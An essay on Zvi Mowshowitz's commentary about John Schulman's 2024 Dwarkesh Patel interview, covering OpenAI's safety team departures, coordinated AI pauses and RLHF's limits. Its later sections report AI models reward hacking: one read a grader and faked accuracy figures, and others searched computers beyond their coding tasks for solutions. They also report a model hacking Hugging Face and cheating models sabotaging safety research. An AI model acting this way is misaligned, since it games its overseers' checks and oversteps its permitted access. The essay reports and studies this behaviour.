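# Zvi Mowshowitz on John Schulman's May 2024 interview with Dwarkesh Patel

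## The interview, the resignations at OpenAI and Zvi's response

On 15 May 2024 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*, a long interview with Schulman, who then ran post-training at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. Post-training is the stage that turns a raw language model into a usable assistant. That same week the two leaders of OpenAI's research on controlling future, far more capable systems resigned, and Schulman took over their work. On 21 May the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz published an annotated commentary, *On Dwarkesh's Podcast with OpenAI's John Schulman* (2024), which used the interview to judge whether Schulman was fit for the new job. Zvi liked the candour of the answers but worried that they showed so little caution.

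Schulman specializes in reinforcement learning, which trains a system by scoring its actions and shifting it towards those that score well. He helped found OpenAI in 2015 and led the creation of ChatGPT. He is the first author of the paper on proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm that keeps each update small so that training stays stable. Patel hosts the Dwarkesh Podcast, known for long and fairly technical interviews. Zvi writes the blog *Don't Worry About the Vase*. He publishes five or more long posts a week, according to the show notes for *Pick Your Poison*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution, a podcast on which he has often been a guest. He writes about alignment as a commentator, and has said that his lack of technical training made it hard to argue his case to researchers.

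### The terms of the discussion

Pre-training comes first and uses most of the text. The model learns to predict each token (a word or part of a word) in a vast body of writing from the tokens before it. Training adjusts the model to maximise the sum of log p(next token | previous tokens) over all of that text. Schulman pointed out to Patel that this makes the model well calibrated, meaning that its probabilities tend to match real frequencies. This happens because a model that gives 90% to a continuation that appears only half the time gets a lower total than one that gives it 50%.

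Pre-training produces a "base model", which continues text in any style but isn't trained to be helpful. In an example from RLHF Book's *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was given the words "The president of the United States in 2006 was". It answered George W. Bush, then continued with the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona, as a list on a web page might.

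Schulman says that the base model can take on all kinds of personas and that post-training picks out one of them, a helpful assistant that answers questions and does tasks. The objective also changes, from imitating the web to producing outputs that people like and find useful. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they would prefer, and reinforcement learning then trains the assistant to give answers that the second model rates highly.

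Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches people across most intellectual work, though the speakers use the term loosely. In the interview, Patel pictured a model that one could work with like a human colleague, giving it a task and relying on it to get the task done. Stricter definitions require expert performance at nearly everything. Superintelligence (ASI) is AI more capable than either definition requires.

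Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. Zvi distinguishes "mundane" safety, which means getting present-day models to behave acceptably, from keeping control of systems that can outthink their overseers. Before May 2024, Schulman worked on mundane safety.

### The superalignment team

The other side belonged to the superalignment team, which OpenAI set up in July 2023 under Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist and another cofounder, and Jan Leike, a longtime researcher there. The team had four years to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. OpenAI promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Compute is the processor capacity needed to train and run models.

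Sutskever's departure became public on Tuesday 14 May 2024, and Leike resigned immediately afterwards. Fortune (2024) had reported both departures by the next day, when Patel released the interview. Leike gave no reasons until Friday 17 May, when he wrote in a series of posts that he had disagreed with the leadership about the company's priorities for some time and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He said his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled for compute. He wanted OpenAI to put far more of its effort into preparing for the next generations of models, including work on security, monitoring and alignment. His complaint therefore covered products that OpenAI expected to ship fairly soon, as well as the remote prospect of superintelligence.

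Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cites half a dozen anonymous sources, who all said that the team never received anything close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The team drew on the company's ordinary quarterly allocation, and its superiors routinely refused its requests for extra capacity between budgets. Nobody had fixed how to count the pledge. One source said the team never learned whether it meant 20% in each of four years, 5% a year, or a percent or two at first with most of it at the end. That vagueness makes it hard to say when OpenAI broke the pledge, but it hardly explains the refusals. Five sources said that access got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted with the board to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. One said that the shortage had been there from the start.

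The pledge was also smaller than it sounds. Zvi said on a podcast that week that he expected OpenAI to have ten times as much compute within two years. A fifth of its 2023 compute would then be about 2% of the total, and that fifth was meant to last four years.

OpenAI told the team's remaining members, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the group and reassigning them. It told Bloomberg Law that it was integrating the group more deeply across its research (*OpenAI Dissolves Key Safety Team After Chief Scientist's Exit*, 2024). Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, answered Leike with a long post that stressed rigorous testing and "a very tight feedback loop". Kahn read this as a turn towards testing the models then in development and away from theoretical work on controlling later ones. If Kahn was right, Schulman was a natural successor, since as head of post-training he already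 tested and corrected current models.

### What job Schulman was given

Early accounts differed on how broad Schulman's new role was. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Dissolves 'Superalignment Team,' Distributes AI Safety Efforts Across Organization*, summarising Bloomberg's reporting, described him as the scientific lead for alignment work. Nathan Labenz, who hosts The Cognitive Revolution, understood him to be taking on safety as a whole. Zvi called him "the new head of alignment".

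The firmest evidence is a notice from OpenAI (2024) dated 28 May, a week after Zvi's post. It lists Schulman, as Head of Alignment Science, among the members of a new Safety and Security Committee, which had 90 days to review the company's safeguards and advise the board. The committee also included the Head of Preparedness (Aleksander Madry), the Head of Safety Systems (Lilian Weng) and the Head of Security (Matt Knight). Several people therefore shared responsibility for safety at OpenAI, and Schulman was responsible for the research part. Gulf News' *New committee will spend 90 days evaluating the safeguards* reports the company as saying that the superalignment work would continue under its research unit and Schulman. A spokesperson described the post to CIO Dive as an "expanded role", which suggests that he added it to his existing duties. Leike had a whole team for the problem and,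 at least on paper, a fixed share of compute, but OpenAI announced neither for Schulman.

### Zvi's verdict

Zvi called the conversation a "day minus one" interview. Patel introduced and questioned Schulman as the head of post-training, and Zvi assumed that Schulman did not know what was coming. Consistent with this, the episode came out one day after the resignations. Zvi considered the timing lucky because it showed Schulman thinking aloud before he took charge of alignment, after which he would choose his words with the new role in mind. Zvi also saw it as a reason for leniency, since some of the questions were outside Schulman's job at the time.

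The post opens with Zvi's conclusions, under the heading "The Big Take". Timestamped notes on the podcast follow, in his usual format for such pieces. The main notes report what Patel and Schulman say, and indented notes beneath them give Zvi's comments.

Zvi was "pleasantly surprised and impressed", especially by Schulman's willingness to admit what he did not know. He wrote that Schulman had no good plan for alignment, but was "far less confused about this fact than most others in similar positions". Zvi then asked whether some answers were cause for concern, and replied "Oh, hell yes." He thought Schulman's responses to the idea of AGI arriving early involved far too little slowing down. Schulman also seemed to assume that progress would stay gradual and that familiar techniques such as RLHF would keep working. Leike, whose team had built OpenAI's first language model trained with RLHF,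 did not expect the method to be enough for much more capable systems, and Zvi agreed.

Even so, Zvi concluded that Schulman "seems like the best case scenario to step into this role". He was comparing Schulman with the people who might realistically have got the job. Most of OpenAI's best-known safety researchers had left, and Zvi thought it implausible that anyone still there and willing to work on capabilities would understand the dangers much better. In absolute terms, he considered Schulman's thinking on alignment "not where it needs to be". But Schulman had standing as a cofounder who had created a great deal of value for the company, so he could perhaps fight for resources and procedures, and raise the alarm with the board or the public if necessary. Kahn's sources had said much the same about Sutskever, the only member of the old team with enough political capital to argue for its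 compute.

Zvi had explained why he valued an admission of ignorance a few days earlier, in The Cognitive Revolution's *OpenAI's Safety Team Exodus*, recorded just after Leike's posts appeared. He said he had not yet seen the interview. Judging only by Schulman's previous work, he was dismissive, saying OpenAI had taken "the mundane safety guy" and given him a different problem, where success at the old one was irrelevant. He became more positive when Labenz told him that Schulman had conceded several times that he had no robust plan. Zvi said the best plan is to work out what you are going to do, and the "second best plan" is to know that you don't know and to begin with a blank mind. If a highly capable person arrived on the first day saying that nobody at the company knew how to align such a system, or what to do with it afterwards, and then started from scratch, Zvi would be "perfectly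 happy with that".

This follows from Mowshowitz's view that nobody in the field had a workable solution. He expected Sutskever and Leike's first approach to fail too, but he had been hopeful about them because he thought they would run the experiments, see that the ideas did not work, and discard them. Someone who knows he has no plan can start looking for one, which someone who is sure of a bad plan may never do.

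The argument is sensible but incomplete. Zvi's hypothetical newcomer admits gaps and then rethinks the problem from the ground up. Schulman admitted gaps when Patel pressed him, but the interview could not show whether he would go on to rethink the problem or extend the post-training methods he knew best. Only his time in the job could show that.

### Eleven weeks, and afterwards

On 5 August 2024, about eleven weeks after the first reports of his appointment, Schulman told colleagues that he was leaving for Anthropic, the rival developer that Leike had joined in May. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024), in *OpenAI is suffering an exodus of senior talent*, reported the move along with another executive's exit and a sabbatical for Brockman. Schulman said he was leaving to focus more on alignment and return to hands-on technical work. He added that lack of support was not a reason for his departure, and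 that OpenAI's leaders had been committed to investing in alignment research.

That last remark is the closest thing on the public record to evidence that Schulman won resources, but it is weak evidence. He gave no figures for compute or staff, and people tend to be gracious when they leave a company they helped found. However, OpenAI had by then dropped its policy of cancelling the equity of former employees who criticised it, so he was presumably freer to complain than those who had left in the spring. His account also does not necessarily contradict Leike's, since Leike was describing the months before May.

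No public record shows Schulman securing a compute commitment to replace the lost 20%, or raising an alarm about a model with the board or the public. He may have done either in private. His seat on the Safety and Security Committee gave him a formal channel to do so, but he announced his departure three weeks before the committee's 90 days were up. OpenAI later turned the committee into an independent oversight body of the board, chaired by Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University. Nothing published shows what part Schulman had in the committee's recommendations.

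He stayed at Anthropic for about six months. In February 2025, Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI cofounder John Schulman is joining Mira Murati's startup*, reported that he was moving to the company now known as Thinking Machines. Murati had been OpenAI's chief technology officer, and Kahn's sources had said she was among those involved in turning down the superalignment team's requests for extra compute. By January 2026, according to Fortune (2026), the startup had lost at least six researchers, including cofounder Andrew Tulloch, who went to Meta, but Schulman stayed. When he returned to Patel's podcast in September 2026 for a discussion with two other researchers, Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, introduced him as the chief scientist of Thinking Machines.

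## Schulman's answer on what to do if AGI arrived early

About 15 minutes into the interview, Patel asked what would stop a model from working like a human colleague once it could stay on task for long enough. Schulman expected some obstacle but couldn't say what it would be. Patel replied that OpenAI should be planning for AGI to arrive very soon, and Schulman agreed that this would be reasonable. Patel spent most of the next twelve minutes trying to find out what the plan was.

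### From being careful to a coordinated pause

Patel asked Schulman to suppose that no other bottlenecks remained and AGI arrived in the next year or so. Schulman said OpenAI would want to be careful and might "slow down a little bit on training and deployment" until it was fairly sure it could handle the system safely. The company would need a good idea of what the system could do and what it was going to do, and he called the company's current understanding "still rudimentary in a lot of ways".

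OpenAI already tested its models before releasing them, so Patel asked what the extra care would involve. Schulman suggested not training an even smarter model, or training it very cautiously in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. He also suggested holding back a wide release or limiting its scale. He introduced most of these ideas with "maybe" and gave no rule for choosing among them.

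Patel then said that if AGI turned out to be easier than everyone expected, other companies would soon have it too, and would catch up while OpenAI waited. Schulman said that the game theory was "a little tough to think through". He did not expect AGI the following year, but said it might take only two or three. He proposed that the larger developers agree on limits to deployment or further training. Otherwise, he said, each would keep trying to stay ahead and might compromise on safety.

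This kind of problem is a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that two labs get 3 points each if both pause and 1 point each if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Racing scores higher whatever the other lab does (4 against 3, or 1 against 0), so both race and get 1 point each when they could have had 3. A 2-point penalty for racing would make pausing the better choice, but only if cheaters were caught more than half the time. Schulman's proposal therefore depends on whether labs can check on each other, which he and Patel did not discuss.

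Patel and Schulman did discuss how a pause would end. When Patel first asked what the labs would be waiting for, Schulman said they could pause further training, deployment, or the riskier kinds of training. Patel asked again, and Schulman said, "I don't have a good answer to that." He then argued that a pause was at least feasible, because training the largest models takes so much capital and so many complex parts that few organisations can do it, and nobody is going to recreate one at home. He was not sure how long the labs could keep up such an arrangement, but thought they would be in "an okay position" if they got that far.

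Patel asked, "Would we?" Schulman replied that the labs could deploy once they had solved the technical problems of alignment "well enough", so that AIs would act as extensions of people's wills and nobody could use them to cause a catastrophe. He didn't say how the labs would know they had done this, so Patel asked what would count as proof.

### Small steps instead of a pause

Schulman hoped the labs would never have to lock everything down together, because that would cause a "big buildup in potential energy". He would rather they kept releasing models, each a little better than the last, while making sure safety and alignment improved in step with capability. If things began to look scary, they could slow down.

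Schulman told Patel he had no generic answer for a sudden jump in capability, but he described some precautions. During training, a lab would run many evaluations to look for misbehaviour and abrupt gains in ability. It could also test the model in simulated deployments and have people try to provoke failures (red teaming), under conditions harsher than real use, so that flaws would show up before release. After release, it could monitor the model closely, perhaps using another system to detect signs of trouble. He wanted several layers of defence: a model that behaved well, strong resistance to misuse, and monitoring for whatever the first two missed.

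These are sensible precautions, but they do not really answer Patel's question. Releasing models in small steps is a way to avoid the situation he described, but it offers much less to a lab that already has an AGI, since the smallest step left is a limited release of that same system. Schulman also mentioned pausing training and pausing releases without choosing between them, and the choice matters. If labs stop releasing models but keep training them, the gap between what they have and what the public has seen will grow, which is what Schulman wanted to avoid. Stopping training would limit that gap.

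Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated pausing* had already proposed a fuller answer, a five-step scheme built on tests for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails the tests, its developer pauses some of its work, and other developers are told of the failure and pause related work too. The developers then study the capability, add safeguards, and resume only when they meet set safety thresholds. The scheme leaves open the hardest parts, which are choosing the thresholds and getting rivals to take part. But it ties both the start and the end of a pause to test results, while Schulman's answers to Patel tied neither to them.

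### Right direction, too little alarm

Zvi wrote that Schulman did not know how best to handle AGI arriving early in several places at once, but that Zvi himself had never heard a good plan for that scenario. He found Schulman's speculations "about as directionally correct and helpful as one could hope for", but also wrote that the answers involved "radically insufficient amounts of slowing down, halting and catching fire, freaking out". "Halt and catch fire" is an old programmers' joke about an instruction that makes a computer stop working, and Zvi uses it to mean dropping everything to deal with an emergency.

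Zvi would want a lab to slow down, hold off on training the next model and talk to rivals, as Schulman suggested, but he thought the response was too mild. Schulman proposed to slow down "a little bit" in response to a machine that could do most intellectual work, while admitting that his company barely understood such systems. Zvi thought this mismatch came partly from OpenAI's loose use of the word AGI and partly from Schulman's not appreciating the stakes.

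Zvi also objected that OpenAI as a whole was relying on gradual change. If each model is only slightly more capable than the last, a lab can learn a good deal about the new one from tests of the old one, and it has time to react to bad signs. After a large jump, several safeguards could fail together because people designed all of them for weaker systems. Schulman himself raised the possibility of a jump, but he mostly proposed more testing and monitoring, which Zvi expected to stop working on a system that could outsmart its overseers.

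Some readers on LessWrong, a web forum where people have long debated the dangers of AI, were much harsher. One called the interview "terrifying" and complained that Schulman "sort of handwaves away any talk of future dangers". Another went through Schulman's hedged statements and concluded that he was guessing from general experience, since he did not seem to be describing an existing OpenAI plan. The company's talk of safety struck this reader as "complete lip service". Zvi replied to the first commenter that the interview had gone about as well as it could have. He did not want to see "false confidence in that kind of spot", and he said it was not news that OpenAI had no plan for the scenario.

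The critics were right that there was no plan, and Zvi did not dispute this. Schulman spoke throughout about what "we might want" to do and never mentioned a threshold, a procedure or a conversation with another lab. The charge of hand-waving is also fair for his answer about proof, where he switched to a scenario he preferred.

"Lip service" implies that Schulman was insincere, and little in the transcript supports this. He himself brought up holding off on training a smarter model and agreeing on limits with competitors, either of which could cost OpenAI a lot of money. He also admitted that he didn't know when he could easily have given a vague reassurance. Zvi's reading fits the exchange best, though it is rather generous to OpenAI. "I don't know" is a good starting point for a researcher, but it is less reassuring from a senior figure at a company that, by his own account, might be two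 or three years from AGI.

### Keeping people in charge of firms

The same problem came up again an hour into the interview, this time about ordinary businesses rather than AI labs. Schulman hoped people would continue to direct what AIs do. He thought society might not want to let AIs run whole firms right away, even if they could do it successfully, and that people should keep overseeing the important decisions.

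Patel doubted that competition would allow this, and cited Amdahl's law, a rule from computing for how much a whole process speeds up when only part of it does. If AI does a share p of the work and does it s times faster, the whole firm speeds up by a factor of 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s). If AI does 90% of the work ten times faster and people do the rest at their old pace, the firm speeds up by a factor of 1 / (0.1 + 0.09), or about 5.3. A competitor that used only AI would speed up by a factor of ten.

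As AI gets faster, keeping the human share of the work small does less to prevent a slowdown. If AI were 100 times faster than people, a firm that left them 1% of the work, perhaps as supervisors, would speed up about 50 times, half as much as a firm that left them none. Patel thought firms that kept people in the loop would lose to firms that didn't, and that the same would be true of countries.

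The formula assumes that the machines stand idle while people check their work. In practice, supervisors could check some work while the rest carried on. Speed also isn't all that matters in business. Schulman said AI-run firms might do better most of the time but occasionally fail in a big way, because AIs could cope badly with very strange situations. If the law held people accountable for the damage, owners would have more reason to keep a person in charge. He thought such practical considerations would favour human oversight, at least in the near future. He thought it might be fine to let AIs run the firms if alignment were completely solved and they were more accountable than people, but he called that "pretty far out".

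If firms without people did win, Schulman said, governments would obviously need to ban them. Patel pointed out that somebody would have to define the important processes, monitor every company and get every country to cooperate. He asked what would happen if China refused. Schulman said either all countries would have to accept the rules or all the providers of models and their infrastructure would have to impose them. He conceded this was "definitely going to be non-trivial".

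Zvi wrote that Schulman had "some common confusions about regulatory options" and about where anyone can usefully intervene in a competitive race, which he found understandable because policy wasn't Schulman's job. Zvi's summary doesn't list the confusions, but the proposed ban is an obvious candidate, since inspectors would have to look inside millions of firms. Going through the model providers is more promising because there are so few of them. Schulman had earlier given the same reason for thinking labs could coordinate a pause, so both of his answers depend on a handful of competitors agreeing to hold back.

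### Coordination among the labs in 2026

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for slowing automated AI development. Schulman, by then at Thinking Machines, is the first signatory listed, and Leike signed too. Schulman had told Patel in 2024 that labs would probably need to coordinate if AGI came early. In a personal comment, he now wrote that he would like labs to "start designing these mechanisms voluntarily, even before the USG [US government] gets involved".

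The signatories said that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the same problem and reported that OpenAI's Altman had discussed the "need" to slow down. Patel's question about China was also still being debated. Fortune (2026) reported the long-held belief that a pause would give China an advantage, and that some experts had suggested a deal modelled on nuclear arms control.

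Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, endorsed the statement and stressed that it called for preparation, not yet for a change of pace. Until shortly before, he would have opposed forcing the labs to slow down, because it was too early and the tools for doing it were poor. This helps explain his 2024 criticism of Schulman, which was about how a lab should react once AGI had arrived. He then learned that an internal OpenAI model had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and now thought that OpenAI in particular "may need to halt and catch fire". He had used the same phrase two years earlier for what was missing from Schulman's answers. He noted that Altman said the company had at least partly done so.

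The heads of rival companies then took up the idea. Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that each developer give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and that governments seek a global arrangement. He also had an answer to Patel's question about what a pause would be for. He wrote that extra time would have been of little use in 2023, because models were too weak for anyone to learn much about the dangers from them. He called current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight" and thought that studying them for even a year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

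Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably. Karpf was wary of letting the industry police itself, and pointed out that Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing to go public. Still, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the labs to set up a mutually agreed pacing framework immediately, in a letter on the New York State Assembly website (2026).

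Antitrust law may prevent labs from slowing down together, because it restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they produce. Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. Labs can voluntarily design a mechanism for coordinating, as Schulman wants, but they may need the government's help to use it.

Supporters of pacing also disagree about how much to slow down. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He proposed legislation that would include a speed limit to keep AI from taking over the work of improving itself. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agreed with parts of this but judged the safety standards that Anthropic holds up as an example "still woefully inadequate". He agreed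 with Amodei that AI companies should remain liable for harm they cause, but doubted that liability could "do the job on its own". Schulman had also treated liability as only part of an answer when he suggested it to Patel as a way to change the incentives of AI-run firms. When Zvi returned to The Cognitive Revolution in 2026, he was still weighing the dangers of one dominant developer against those of several.

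The closest answer to "until what?" came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, in November. According to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), Pachocki suggested that labs adopt common limits based on pre-training loss and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower loss means a better model. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded by publishing his company's loss curve, but warned that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It doesn't account for the reinforcement learning that follows pre-training. A lab could therefore stay within a loss limit while training its models to carry out much longer and harder projects, where Schulman had expected large gains.

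Any such limit also needs someone to check it. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic offered to report how much of its research AI performs, how well people oversee its AI agents and how it divides up its computing power. It also let an outside evaluator, METR, examine how much AI was speeding up its research, which led to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Those developers would therefore have to trust METR on much of what it found.

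## Whether post-training would keep more capable systems safe

Schulman hoped to reach AGI through small, steadily safer releases, an approach that depended heavily on post-training, his speciality. He told Patel that a lab should make sure nothing in training gives a model a reason to turn against the lab, and that this "doesn't seem like the hardest thing to do."

### How post-training shapes an assistant

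Post-training gives a base model a single character, and Schulman said the choice of character mattered. OpenAI's earlier instruction-following models had to complete a text helpfully, a vague task that confused both the models and the people labelling the data. Chat was easier because people already had an idea of what a helpful robot should be like, and the chat model had a more coherent personality.

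RLHF uses a reward model to predict raters' preferences. The model gives each answer a score r. In the standard version, the predicted probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of one point means about 73%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the raters' choices as closely as possible.

Developers usually subtract a penalty from these scores during training if the assistant drifts too far from the starting model, because a reward model is only reliable on the kind of text it was trained on. Without the penalty, the assistant can write odd text that scores well but that no rater would like.

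Schulman acknowledged flaws in the ratings. OpenAI tended to train on one message at a time, so a long answer that covered every possibility looked more complete than a short one that asked a question. He thought this might be one reason the models were so wordy. He also suspected some raters pasted their tasks into a chatbot and copied out the result.

Nobody can collect ratings for every situation, so the method depends on models applying what they learn to new situations. Schulman said that an assistant trained only on English data also behaves sensibly in Spanish, because it "latches onto the right, helpful persona". Models trained only on text similarly behaved reasonably with images.

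Schulman described a case from the early days of ChatGPT, when the model would claim to have sent an email or called an Uber, which it could not do. OpenAI wrote a small number of examples, "something like 30" as Schulman remembered it, in which the assistant explained that it lacked such abilities, and mixed them in with the other training data. These examples fixed the problem, and the model also became more honest about abilities they did not mention.

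### What 100 points of Elo measured

Patel said that the current GPT-4 scored about 100 Elo points higher than the original and asked whether post-training was the reason. Schulman said it explained most of the gain. He credited more and better data, different kinds of annotation, and repeated rounds of releasing a model and learning from its use.

Elo is a rating system from chess. To rate chatbots with it, people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. A model that leads by d points should win a share of 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)) of the comparisons, counting a tie as half a win. For d = 100, this is 1 / (1 + 0.562), or about 64%. Voters clearly favored the newer GPT-4, but would still have preferred the original about a third of the time.

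In his notes, Zvi linked the figure to GPT-4o, which OpenAI announced two days before the interview came out. He wrote that the 100-point gain came from pre-release tests and that the released model had gained less. A LessWrong reader thought Zvi had the wrong models and that Patel was comparing the original GPT-4 with GPT-4 Turbo, which the reader believed had the same pre-training and more post-training. GPT-4o was probably a newly trained model, so comparing it with GPT-4 could not isolate the effect of post-training.

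The reader was probably right about which models Patel meant. Schulman said OpenAI was still releasing its Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave. OpenAI published it on 8 May, five days before announcing GPT-4o, so the interview seems to have been recorded before either event.

The same question came up about GPT-4o that week. Alexandr Wang, whose company Scale AI sold training data to AI labs, credited nearly all of the model's gains to post-training. In *AI #65*, Zvi (2024) thought the model might have topped the Elo rankings because OpenAI had aimed its post-training at winning them. RLHF trains a model to please raters, and an Elo score measures how often it pleases voters, so a higher score is weak evidence of greater capability and weaker evidence of greater safety.

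### The Flask app and the takeover

Schulman said that RLHF "does feel very safe even though the models are very smart". He reasoned that the model's only aim is to write a message that people will approve of.

He recognised that tools could change this. If a model takes a long series of actions before producing a result, it might have an incentive to do "a lot of wacky things" that would make no sense to a person. Even then, he thought, its only incentive might be to produce a very good result.

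He then brought up instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different goals would seek the same means, such as resources and power. Whatever an agent is trying to do, it is more likely to succeed if it stays switched on, it has plenty of money and computing power, and nobody can stop it. An agent that plans well enough would therefore seek these things even if nobody had made it want them.

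Schulman found it hard to believe that a model given a well-specified task, such as writing a Flask app (a small Python web application), would decide that it had to take over the world first. But he accepted that an instruction such as "make money" might lead to "some nefarious behavior as an instrumental goal".

Building an app, unlike making money, has an end point, but that does not by itself limit the effort an agent puts into it. Suppose an agent has a 95% chance of delivering a working app with the computer it has, and a 97% chance if it first takes over a second computer for extra testing. If it cares only about success, it will take over the second computer.

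For a weak agent, a bid for power would be a bad plan even on these terms, since people would notice and stop the agent before it finished the app. That changes as agents become more capable, so the harmlessness of the models Schulman had worked with is little evidence that later ones will be harmless. But the argument assumes an agent that considers every possible plan and picks the one most likely to succeed. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour earned reward in training, and no model has earned reward by taking over the world. Schulman's confidence about the Flask app is reasonable if training mostly produces habits, but much less so if it produces a general skill at finding whatever works.

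### Objections from Zvi and Leike

Zvi called Schulman's answer on instrumental convergence "worrisome". He thought Schulman was too quick to dismiss the possibility that an AI with a bounded task would act outside the task's intuitive scope. He credited Schulman with understanding the idea at a basic level and admitting that it was a problem for commands people were likely to give. The AI-run firms that Patel described later in the interview would operate under a command close to "make money".

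Zvi's worry that safeguards could fail together applies to post-training too. A system that can outwit its developers may have options they did not foresee and a reason to behave differently than it did in training. The 30 examples corrected a fault that any user could see, since no email had arrived, but developers can't write examples to correct a fault they haven't noticed.

Leike's doubts about RLHF started with its reliance on human raters. When OpenAI announced the superalignment team in 2023, it explained that RLHF depends on human supervision, and that people could not reliably supervise systems much smarter than themselves. A rater who can't tell a sound plan from a convincing but flawed one will reward both. Zvi said on The Cognitive Revolution that Leike had explained publicly why RLHF was no solution, once in Zvi's presence. Zvi called relying only on post-training to make an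 AGI safe "basically a pipe dream", and warned that some systems could be dangerous even during training.

Zvi said this before he had seen the interview, and it doesn't quite describe Schulman's position. Schulman also wanted testing, monitoring and protection against misuse. He conceded to Patel that for higher-stakes uses OpenAI would have to think about RLHF "in a much different way", and that current methods "might not be completely sufficient".

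That concession is narrower than it sounds, because Schulman was worried about compromises between people. Patel had asked what it would mean for AIs that run firms to be aligned, and Schulman answered by discussing whose wishes should count. The parties he listed, whose demands may conflict, were the user, the developer who builds on the model, OpenAI and the rest of humanity. Leike's problem would remain even if they all wanted the same thing, because they still could not tell whether the system was giving it to them.

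### What models do with bounded coding tasks

Reward hacking means earning a reward without doing the intended task. Schulman had known about the problem since at least 2016, when he co-authored *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an early catalogue of such failures. *Terminal Wrench* (2026), a collection of 331 test environments in which models can cheat, lists that paper as its first reference. Since the interview, labs have trained models heavily on programming tasks with automatic tests, the kind of well-specified work Schulman thought safe.

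*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models from four companies multi-step jobs such as searching logs and processing data. Every job had an honest solution but also allowed shortcuts. In one job, a model had to prepare data, train a small predictive model and report its accuracy. DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the script that checked submissions and found that it never opened the trained model. It then made up plausible accuracy figures and submitted them with an empty file.

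R1-Zero cheated most, at 13.9%. DeepSeek-V3, which has the same architecture and pre-training but was post-trained mainly by imitating examples, cheated 0.6% of the time. If each step in a chain of tasks counts separately, R1-Zero cheated on about 25 of 180 tasks and DeepSeek-V3 on one. This is consistent with reinforcement learning encouraging cheating but doesn't prove it, because the two models' post-training also differed in other ways. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never cheated on the standard tasks. Some models that rarely cheated on those tasks cheated more often on harder versions.

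In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) tested newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3, on 20 programming tasks from three large open-source projects, with three runs per task. Some tasks were even narrower than a Flask app, such as correcting a malformed email address in a copyright notice. Gui had removed the official solutions from the test environment and cut off the internet. Nearly every model still looked for a solution someone else had written, mostly on the hardest tasks. Typically a model made an honest attempt, got stuck, and searched the project's records. Some went on to search the rest of the computer. Gui notes that on a programmer's own machine, the same search would reach private files and passwords.

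Some of this may be innocent, since a programmer might also look through installed software to see what a project depends on. But the results count against one step in Schulman's argument, his assumption that a model with a bounded task would have no incentive beyond producing a very good result. Training rewards a result that passes the test, and when honest work is difficult, finding or faking the answer may be easier. The models in Gui's study went beyond the intuitive scope of their tasks, as Zvi had warned, though only to complete them.

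Gui believes that the models learned this in training environments that accidentally contained the answers. The experiment did not examine their training, but such leaks happen. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a training run in which developers made 305 fixes across 114 collections of environments. One public environment exposed the official solution in the project's history, and another revealed the names of hidden tests.

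Fixes like these help a lot. When Thaman closed off the shortcuts, cheating fell by 5.7 percentage points, a relative drop of 87.7%, and the models completed as many tasks as before. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), researchers trained two models on ordinary coding tasks that nobody had deliberately made easy to cheat on, then gave them problems whose tests contradicted the instructions, so the models could pass only by cheating. On one set of these problems, the models cheated 0.5% and 6.4% of the time, compared with 52% and 13% after training on tasks designed to be cheated on. On another set, ordinary training reduced cheating.

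This supports Schulman's view that developers can avoid giving a model bad incentives, at least while they can find the flaws in their own tests. But the *Avalon-M1* team audited its environments before training and still found many of the problems only once increasingly capable agents were trying to earn rewards. Zvi expected that patching problems as they appear, as the team did, would stop working once a system is better than its developers at finding flaws.

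### Whether cheating spreads to other behaviour

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models that learn to cheat on tests may also misbehave in more serious ways. They trained models in some of the company's real coding environments, after training them on documents that described ways to cheat. The models that learned to cheat also cooperated with malicious users and sabotaged safety research.

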